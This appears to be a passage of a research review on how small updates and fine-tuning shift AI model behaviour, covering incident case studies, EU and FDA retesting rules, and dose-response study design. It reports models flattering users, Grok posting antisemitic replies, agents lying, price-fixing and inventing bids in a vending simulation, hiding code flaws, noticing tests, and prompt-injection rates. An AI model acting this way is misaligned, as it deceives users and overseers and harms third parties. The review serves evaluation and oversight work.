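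Continued training can also undo a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented emergent misalignment by restricting certain internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

### Repeated tests under one model name

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so an evaluator may see a change they didn't make. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest" from mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the positive behaviour was about ten times as common as the negative.

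ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly unchanged between the same two periods, so a difference in the testing is less likely to have caused the reversal. The name refers only to the latest version, and as Kaplan notes, the provider can assign it to a new model at any time.

One test casts some doubt on whether using a model name with a fixed date protects a study from unannounced updates. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and eight more in June, each scored for how strongly the model's preferences as an evaluator shaped an agent's behaviour. The score averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible cause. A fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros, although the paper reports checking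 the procedure and the model's name.

Comparisons like these need an estimate of ordinary noise. Kaplan points to a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that also put the same questions to the same version twice, and found that the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Comparing two samples from an unchanged system is called a null test, and a real update has to produce a larger difference than the null test does.

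Some changes last only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested several chatbots twice a day. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgements changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. Two tests a month apart could easily have missed both changes, or caught one and made it look like a lasting trend, so the timing of repeated measurements matters as well as their number.

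## Reports from deployed systems

Developers sometimes publish an explanation when an update to an AI product goes badly wrong. These accounts are less controlled than experiments, but they describe products that millions of people use and to which developers make many changes at once. Five of them, from 2025 and 2026, give enough detail to compare what the developer expected with what happened.

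A small change can have unexpected effects for several reasons. It may interact with another change, affect situations the developer wasn't trying to change (wide generalisation), or have effects that feed back into the system's later inputs. The effect may also be ordinary, but unexpected because the tests didn't measure it. The table gives the explanation that the evidence best supports in each case.

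| Case | Best-supported explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Measurement failure | Interaction |
| Grok, July 2025 | Wide generalisation | Interaction, feedback |
| "Goblin", 2025 to 2026 | Wide generalisation | Feedback |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Measurement failure | Interaction |
| Claude Opus 4.7's business training | Wide generalisation | Other differences between the models |

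None of the developers published results from varying the size of the change that caused the problem, so these cases can't show whether behaviour shifted in proportion to its size or only once the change passed a threshold.

### The flattering GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and so didn't announce it in advance.

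OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, finishing the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem with the model's behaviour was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

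A weakness of the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, that preference would both make the model too agreeable during training and improve its results on the test.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three new rewards gives the flattering answer 1.2 points more. With one new reward, the honest answer leads by 1.8 points, and with two it leads by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, so training starts to favour it. Testing each new reward separately would not reveal this switch, even though the rewards only add up.

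To show that the changes interacted, OpenAI would need to compare the rate of flattery after each change alone with the rate after all of them. It published no such figures, so the interaction is still a hypothesis. It is well established that OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, so one change could have caused most of the problem and still have looked beneficial by itself. Earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had offered a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

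### Grok's outdated instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code that prepares Grok's input, and the new code unexpectedly added outdated instructions. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes when users had not asked for such content. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

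xAI's full statement, reposted on the page *groks instructies*, describes the company's usual tests. xAI evaluates a new model by itself, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including its system prompt. The statement doesn't mention whether the code update went through these tests. Since nobody had meant to change the instructions, there was presumably no prediction to check either.

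xAI found the cause through ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. They pointed to three instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused.

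This looks like wide generalisation, because instructions that were largely about style changed which opinions the bot expressed. The evidence is better than in the GPT-4o case, since an ablation tests a suspected cause directly. But xAI published no rates of bad replies, so we can't tell whether each line contributed to them by itself or only in combination with the others.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, offers a rival explanation based on an earlier change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is also sceptical of xAI's account, and notes that the revised instructions still encouraged such claims if the evidence supported them. If Grok recovered with that line still in place, the line could not have caused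 the failure by itself, though it could have made the outdated instructions more harmful.

Grok had failed in a similar way two months earlier. US lawmakers wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. Reviewing prompt edits wouldn't necessarily catch instructions that other code inserts, which may be why the July change got through.

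The July failure also affected Grok's later behaviour. During the incident the bot had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a popular joke online. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the joke and repeated the name. Deleting the outdated instructions couldn't prevent this, because the earlier replies had already changed what Grok would find. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity.

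### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's models gradually developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained them with a reward meant to encourage a playful style in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures.

No evaluation score fell, so nothing prompted an early investigation. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which didn't seem especially alarming. The connection to the Nerdy personality emerged only some months later, after GPT-5.4, when the word became even more common. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions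 per response were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI also found that, as training continued, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the model received the reward only when the prompt was present.

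Equal proportional rises can look very different in percentage points. Suppose the share of responses that mention a goblin rose from 1% to 5% with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. The first rise is 4 points and the second is 0.04, so an evaluator might conclude that the habit stayed confined to the Nerdy prompt. In log-odds, both rises are between 1.6 and 1.7 units, which suggests that the habit spread almost completely to responses without the prompt.

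The tracking is good evidence of wide generalisation, but the evidence for feedback is more circumstantial. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's outputs, developers used some of those outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model then produced the words even more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. GPT-5.5 also used them more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality before launching GPT-5.5.

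However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI identified the cause, so the reward may still have been affecting it directly. To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing the words. Making both changes was sensible, but it can't show how much the reward and the examples had each contributed. Removing only the reward would have shown whether the examples could sustain the habit by themselves.

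### Three changes that looked like one decline

The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt was one of three changes that led to complaints about the tool over a longer period. The first change came on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users preferred the earlier setting, and Anthropic restored it on 7 April.

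Anthropic intended the second change to make sessions that had been idle for over an hour cheaper to resume, by clearing the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change was the length limit. The periods below are calculated from the dates Anthropic gives.

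| Period in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and the bug |
| 7 to 9 April | The bug |
| 10 to 15 April | None |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit |

The changes also affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Someone who compared the tool on 1 March and 12 April might have found no difference.

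The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic's own use of the tool. It appeared only after a session had been idle, so a test that always started a fresh session would have missed it. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

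To investigate the length limit, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and measured each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic says the length limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, so they may have interacted. Removing one line shows its effect while the other lines are present. To establish an interaction, Anthropic would also need to measure the line's effect without the others, and it hasn't published that comparison. Measurement failure is therefore the safer classification for both the bug and the length limit. The lower effort setting doesn't quite fit any of the four categories, because the tests correctly predicted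 the direction of its effect but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

### Training for business, and its removal

Claude Opus 4.7 had some training in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the decision and some of its drawbacks.

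The clearest downside appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The table shows how much money each model had at the end.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Andon Labs, which makes the Vending-Bench test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. It also negotiated worse, agreeing to prices about twice as high. But Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking it had seen in several earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often.

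The loss of business skill was probably smaller than the Max results suggest. At that setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 therefore had to condense its record of earlier events more often, and forgot more. More effort raised Opus 4.7's final balance and lowered Opus 4.8's. If these differences are larger than the noise between runs, the model version and the effort setting interact, and no change of scale could remove the interaction, because the effects have opposite signs. But the interaction may not come from the business training, since the two models differ in many other ways.

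Those other differences also make it hard to tell how much the removal improved honesty. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, but doesn't link this to the business training. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that removing the training against hostile agents caused this. That seems plausible, but testing it would require two models that differ only in this training.

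In later models, honesty and profit didn't simply trade off. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went back to some deceptive negotiating tactics and still earned less than Opus 4.7. In separate simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

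If Anthropic is right that training on one kind of task made the model less honest more generally, the case is best classified as wide generalisation. The finding comes from Anthropic's internal investigation, and the company hasn't published the comparison behind it.

### Which changes become reports

All five cases involve an unwelcome surprise, because developers rarely write long explanations of small changes that worked as expected. The cases prove that such surprises happen but provide almost no evidence of how often. If a company makes 1,000 small changes in a year and publishes ten reports of failures, perhaps 1% of its changes failed and it reported every failure, or perhaps 10% failed and it noticed and reported only a tenth of them.

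According to OpenAI's account, the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, often combining many minor adjustments in one update. One of the five had a serious problem, which is a high rate per update. The rate per adjustment could be very low, but the account doesn't give the number of adjustments.

Reports also overrepresent failures that are easy to see. Anyone can notice the word "goblin" and count how often it appears, but a model that became slightly worse at weighing evidence might never attract attention. Problems in popular products are more likely to be reported because more people use them. Developers have little reason to investigate a small change that turns out much better than expected, so incident reports make surprises look more harmful than they are.

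Looking for causes after the fact introduces another bias. If investigators check 40 recent changes with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they can expect to flag about two even if none of the changes mattered. They may then report whichever one makes the best story. Removing the suspected cause and testing again reduces this risk, so the ablations for Grok and Claude Code are more convincing than OpenAI's early assessment of GPT-4o.

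The companies also have an interest in how readers understand their failures. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of its underlying language model, which is more reassuring than a problem with the model would be. Some statements are more credible because they are embarrassing, such as OpenAI's admission that it was wrong to launch despite its testers' doubts.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassurances go further than its evidence, partly because the model can often detect when it is being tested. This matters for the apparent gains in honesty. Andon Labs noticed that Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation, and that when it refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so because of the consequences rather than the ethics.

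Companies can also change what they publish from one model to the next. The Opus 4.8 system card has sections on Vending-Bench and on Andon Labs' testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, lists neither section in its table of contents. It called Opus 5 the company's most aligned model on an automated audit. Ten days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for leaving the test out, but someone who read only the system cards would not have known that this behaviour had returned.

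### What a log of changes would add

A developer could remove much of this bias by recording every change, including those that turn out to be harmless. Each entry would say what changed, when, and for which models and users. Before testing, the developer would also record the expected effect on named measures, with a range, and then add the actual result later, whatever it was.

Such a log would supply the missing denominator and show how accurate the predictions were. If staff give 80% ranges for 200 changes, about 40 results should fall outside them. If 80 do, the staff are overconfident. The log could also show whether they tend to underestimate large effects. A collection of failures cannot show this because it includes only the cases where someone was badly wrong.

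A developer that merges several updates could predict the merged model's behaviour by adding up the logged effects of each change. A large gap between the prediction and the result would suggest that some of the changes interact. This would take little extra work for a developer that already tests each change separately, but finding out which changes interact would require testing particular combinations.

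Dates would have helped the Claude Code investigators, who had to match complaints to three changes that were made and later reversed. Anthropic has since adopted part of this approach, though it doesn't mention recording predictions. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

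A log can still miss changes and their effects. Nobody knew about the July change to Grok's instructions, so it would have been logged only if software had recorded the full text that the model received. If OpenAI had predicted in April 2025 that results on its existing tests would not change, that prediction would have counted as largely correct, because none of those tests measured flattery. Saving a sample of each version's answers would help with the second problem. People could apply a new measure, such as how often a model mentions goblins, to the answers from every earlier version and find out when the change began.

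## Rules on when a changed system must be tested again

Nobody can run a full set of tests after every change, so regulators and developers write rules about which changes need one. Some rules depend on the resources used to make a change, such as the computing power for extra training. Others depend on how the change affected the system. Rules of the first kind leave most small changes untested. Regulators and developers may choose them because they think small changes have small effects, or just because the rules are easy to apply.

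### One third of the original training compute

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document them. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The Act doesn't specify when an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give an "indicative criterion", under which the modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

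Compute is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed trigger instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes an earlier draft with a trigger of around 3 × 10²¹. The final version's trigger is about a hundred times higher than that for an original model that took 10²⁴ operations to train.

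Kaplan's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful medical advice used far less than a third of the original training compute, yet the model's rate of acceptable replies fell by 25 to 31 points. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so for further training of the same model, the fraction is about the amount of new text divided by the amount of original text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the trigger is about 5 trillion. Kaplan's 6,000 answers total 3 million tokens, using a high estimate of 500 tokens each. Even several passes through them would use only a few millionths of the trigger.

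The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, and it calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It doesn't claim that changes below the trigger are harmless. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that, because the threshold is high, most people who fine-tune models don't take on the duties of a provider. The Commission expects a modification above the trigger to change a model significantly, but this doesn't rule out large effects from some modifications that use little compute.

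The underlying test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so a small modification could in principle make the modifier a provider. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

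The trigger applies only when someone other than the original provider changes the model. Any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess them throughout that lifecycle.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of these concerned independent testing and the monitoring of models after release.

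### Substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, counts as a new system and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

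This definition is already law, but the duties it triggers don't apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the revised start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

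*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer whose staff change the scoring weights in a recruitment system and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. They change no code and do no training, so the change would not reach a compute threshold, but the system may now treat some groups of applicants differently. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on how broadly the vendor defined the original assessment, so vendors have some control over how often anyone has to repeat it.

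An operator may have to test a changed system to find out whether it needs testing. The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr discusses, lets makers skip tests of anything a modification doesn't affect. This is reasonable for a machine whose engineers can trace what a new part does, but risky for a language model, because fine-tuning on a small dataset can change behaviour on unrelated subjects.

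### Plans for future changes

Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices, called "predetermined change control plans". Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

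A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release a change that follows it without applying again. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to discuss how one change affects another and what all of them would do together. A threshold applied to each change separately would miss these interactions.

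Such a plan suits a device with a narrow task. A company whose software detects tumours can list the likely updates and measure missed tumours after each one. But a chatbot developer could follow a plan exactly and still release a model that flatters its users, if the plan didn't include a test for flattery.

Even a well-tested change can cause problems in a connected system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive the patient's ward alarm is. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. If the update lowers a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 9%, and the alarm is set to be less sensitive below 10%, staff may get a later warning about that patient, even though the second system hasn't changed.

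### Updates to the most advanced models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers can use these commitments to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as dates, amounts of compute or the addition of new tools. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

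One ground for reassessment is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), whether from further training, new tools or more computing at run time. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed model. Providers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed, are about to be replaced or are similarly safe to one already assessed.

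These rules set no minimum size for a change, so they suit small interventions much better than the one-third criterion does. But they depend on the provider's own expectations. A provider that expects an update to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the one that made GPT-4o flattering, might see no grounds for a full reassessment unless the lighter tests happened to measure the behaviour that changed.

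### From compute to capability in company frameworks

The leading AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, and the early versions relied on "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. They called for new tests of dangerous capabilities at these points:

| Company | Date of framework | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
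| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

These triggers don't depend on capability rising in proportion to compute, since going from 1 unit of compute to 4 counts the same as going from 25 to 100. They work only if a model doesn't gain too much capability within a single fourfold step. Anthropic and Google DeepMind evidently didn't think compute alone was enough, since they also set time limits. These covered improvements from fine-tuning, which uses so little compute that it might never set off the compute trigger.

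Later versions put more weight on capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers deployment changes that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable, and minor updates that produce unexpectedly large gains in capability. Someone has to test a minor update at least briefly to discover such a gain.

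Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses an "alert threshold", a test result meant to warn staff that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. Setting the threshold requires forecasting how fast the capability will grow between tests. If the capability rises sharply past some point, the warning could come too late.

A company can also change the threshold against which it judges a changed model. Mowshowitz reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which applied when Claude Opus 4.8 came out in 2026, narrowed the description of its most serious biological threat from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers this a weakening, because a model could meet the old description without meeting the new one.

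### Comparison with a stronger model

Anthropic didn't write a new risk report for Opus 4.8, because it had already assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had held back from general release. It also skipped some manual tests of whether Opus 4.8 could help people make weapons.

The reasoning is often sound. Suppose an attack requires a minimum level of skill in biology. If the stronger model falls short of that level, and the weaker model has no more of that skill, the weaker model falls short too. Evaluators need to know only how the two models rank in that skill, not the shape of a response curve.

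The order has to hold for the particular skill, though. Mowshowitz notes that a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual refusals was better than Mythos at running an influence campaign, even though Mythos was stronger overall. The Code of Practice deals with this by treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk only if it scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

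The argument fails altogether for tendencies, because a less capable model may be more likely to misbehave. Suppose a strong model attempts some harmful action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds 80% of the time, while a weaker one attempts it in 1 of every 1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. Over the same number of tasks, the weaker model would complete the harmful action five times as often.

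Opus 4.8 shows that tendencies and vulnerabilities don't simply follow capability. It was more capable than Opus 4.7, released six weeks earlier, but on one measure the success rate of prompt injection rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. On a test of social bias, its accuracy on questions that the text clearly answered fell from 81% to 72%, and it more often responded that these questions had no answer.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8's alignment separately rather than relying on the comparison for these traits. It judged the overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for models before Mythos. The Code is weaker here because it lets a provider treat a model as similarly safe if there are no *known* differences in propensities that the provider could reasonably foresee raising the risk. A provider that has done little testing will know of few differences. It is supposed to allow a wide safety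 margin for uncertainty, but treating the model as similarly safe also exempts it from bringing in independent evaluators, who might have found the differences.

Mowshowitz also worries that a company could hold back a strong model as too dangerous, then use that model's existence to excuse a weaker one from precautions. He doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing each new model with one whose risks it has judged acceptable, as the Code requires for models released since its publication.

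### Inputs or effects?

The best argument for input thresholds is that people can apply them before making a change. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and a regulator can check the figure without having to settle how to measure behaviour. Full testing is also slow. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a developer that released a change every week and evaluated each one would always have about four evaluations under way.

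A compute threshold can miss important changes. The experiments on training data show that behaviour can shift a great deal after very little training, and changes to prompts, settings and tools involve no training at all. The threshold can also be too strict, since someone who trains a model heavily on ordinary text in another language might pass the one-third threshold without making the model more dangerous.

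The case against a threshold seems decisive if nothing else prompts a test, since the threshold exempts many of the changes that have caused trouble. The case is much weaker if every change gets a short set of tests, with a full assessment when the results shift. The threshold can then require a full assessment of very large changes even when the short tests show no shift.

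## Study designs and controls that reveal nonlinear and dynamic effects

Even when a rule requires a new test, the test's design determines whether it could reveal a threshold, an interaction or a delayed effect. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 6,000 answers that its staff have checked, and wants to replace half of them with cheaper, unchecked answers. In a pilot, replacing 10% raised the rate of harmful replies from 4% to 6%. An evaluator has to predict the rate at 50%, then run a study that could show the prediction is wrong.

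### Recording a prediction and a rival

Before training anything, the evaluator should write down a predicted number and at least one other curve that fits the pilot. The rate rises by 2 points for every 10% of the data if the response is proportional, but if the response is proportional in log-odds, the rate starts the same way and then climbs much faster.

| Unchecked share | Proportional in points | Proportional in log-odds |
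|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% (pilot) | 6% | 6% |
| 25% | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 26% |
| 75% | 19% | 51% |
| 100% | 24% | 75% |

The curves differ by 2 points at a 25% dose and by 12 points at 50%. If the test can't reliably detect differences smaller than 5 points, the evaluator couldn't determine which curve is closer from a training run at 25%, even though it would cost as much as a run at 50%.

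The record of a prediction should include a range, such as an 80% chance that the rate falls between 10% and 19%. It should also name the behaviour, the test and the settings, because otherwise it's easy to find some measure afterwards on which the prediction came true.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) recorded predictions in the analysis code before any answers were generated. Two of them were about methods that reduce computation by skipping some of a model's layers. Previous tests had found losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale, and Kaplan predicted the same losses. The actual losses were about twice as large, probably because the new study sampled answers differently and included harder problems. Kaplan had correctly predicted that both methods would reduce quality and which would reduce it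 more, so someone without the recorded numbers could easily have remembered the predictions as successes.

### Choosing the doses

If the company can afford to train a model at the planned dose, the evaluator should test that dose directly. Testing other doses then shows whether the planned dose is near a threshold, and what might happen if the company later uses more unchecked data.

Two doses can't reveal curvature, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. Adding a dose halfway between them allows a simple test:

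curvature = middle result − average of the two end results

In Kaplan's series with reasoning off, acceptable replies fell by 15.0 points at the 50% dose. A straight line between the changes at 0% and 100% would put the fall at 21.5 points, which is 6.5 points larger. Noise and the percentage scale could together account for this gap.

The test also works when a study varies several numerical settings at once. The statistics program Minitab can add "centre points", which are test runs with every setting halfway between its low and high values. If their average result differs from the average across all combinations of low and high values, the response is curved.

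A study that tests only one dose between the two extremes can miss a sharp threshold. If a behaviour rises by 0, 1, 20, 39 and 40 points at doses of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the result at 50% is the average of the results at 0% and 100%, as it would be if the effect were linear. Adding doses at 25% and 75% shows that nearly all the change happens between them. Five evenly spaced doses are therefore a reasonable start.

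Additional runs are most useful at doses where the behaviour changes fastest. With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no effect at doses up to 75% but a clear fall at 90%. A run at about 82% would halve the range in which the threshold could lie, whereas another run at 40% would probably add little. Repeating the 90% run would also be worthwhile, because Kaplan trained only one model at that dose.

Drug researchers have the same problem. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) recommends testing the widest range of doses that is practical and safe. If all the doses are too high or too close together, they may appear equally effective, and the lowest may still be more than patients need. According to the guideline, companies often used to launch drugs at doses that later proved excessive.

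### Controls and the errors they remove

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when every training answer is correct. With reasoning on, Kaplan's unmodified Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests. It refused 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. Training on harmful advice therefore lowered the refusal rate by 24.8 points, but training on correct advice also lowered it by 8.5. Using the model trained on correct advice as a benign control excludes those 8.5 points and leaves a difference of 16.3.

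The 8.5 points could be noise, since this test had only 35 questions. But with reasoning off, training on correct advice lowered refusals by 31 points, so an evaluator without a benign control could have blamed the harmful answers for a large change they didn't cause. Using several harmless datasets, as Chen and colleagues did, also shows how much the effect of harmless training varies.

A sham control goes through the same steps as the intervention but leaves out the active part. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model they had already taught to reason in Greek. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%. It stayed flat in a sham run that gave rewards at random, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The company's sham control could replace 3,000 checked answers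 with 3,000 different checked answers.

Sham controls can also expose software faults. Kaplan's earlier study included a text generation method that runs through a lot of complicated code but leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, apart from rounding. Any loss of quality would therefore indicate a mistake in the code or the test. During development, this check revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like real effects.

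Keeping the dataset the same size separates the effect of the new data from the effect of more training. If the evaluator added 3,000 unchecked answers to the original 6,000, the model would also get 50% more training. Kaplan's series avoided this by replacing answers instead of adding them, but replacement removes good examples while adding bad ones. The comparison should match the planned change, so a company that intends to add unchecked data should compare that with adding the same amount of checked data.

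Nested doses, in which each larger dose includes all the unchecked answers from the smaller ones, remove another source of error. If the evaluator instead picks new unchecked answers for every dose, the 50% sample might do more damage than the 25% sample just because it happens to contain worse answers. An unusual choice of answers at the lowest dose affects the whole nested series, so it helps to repeat one or two doses with a different selection.

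#### Repeated training

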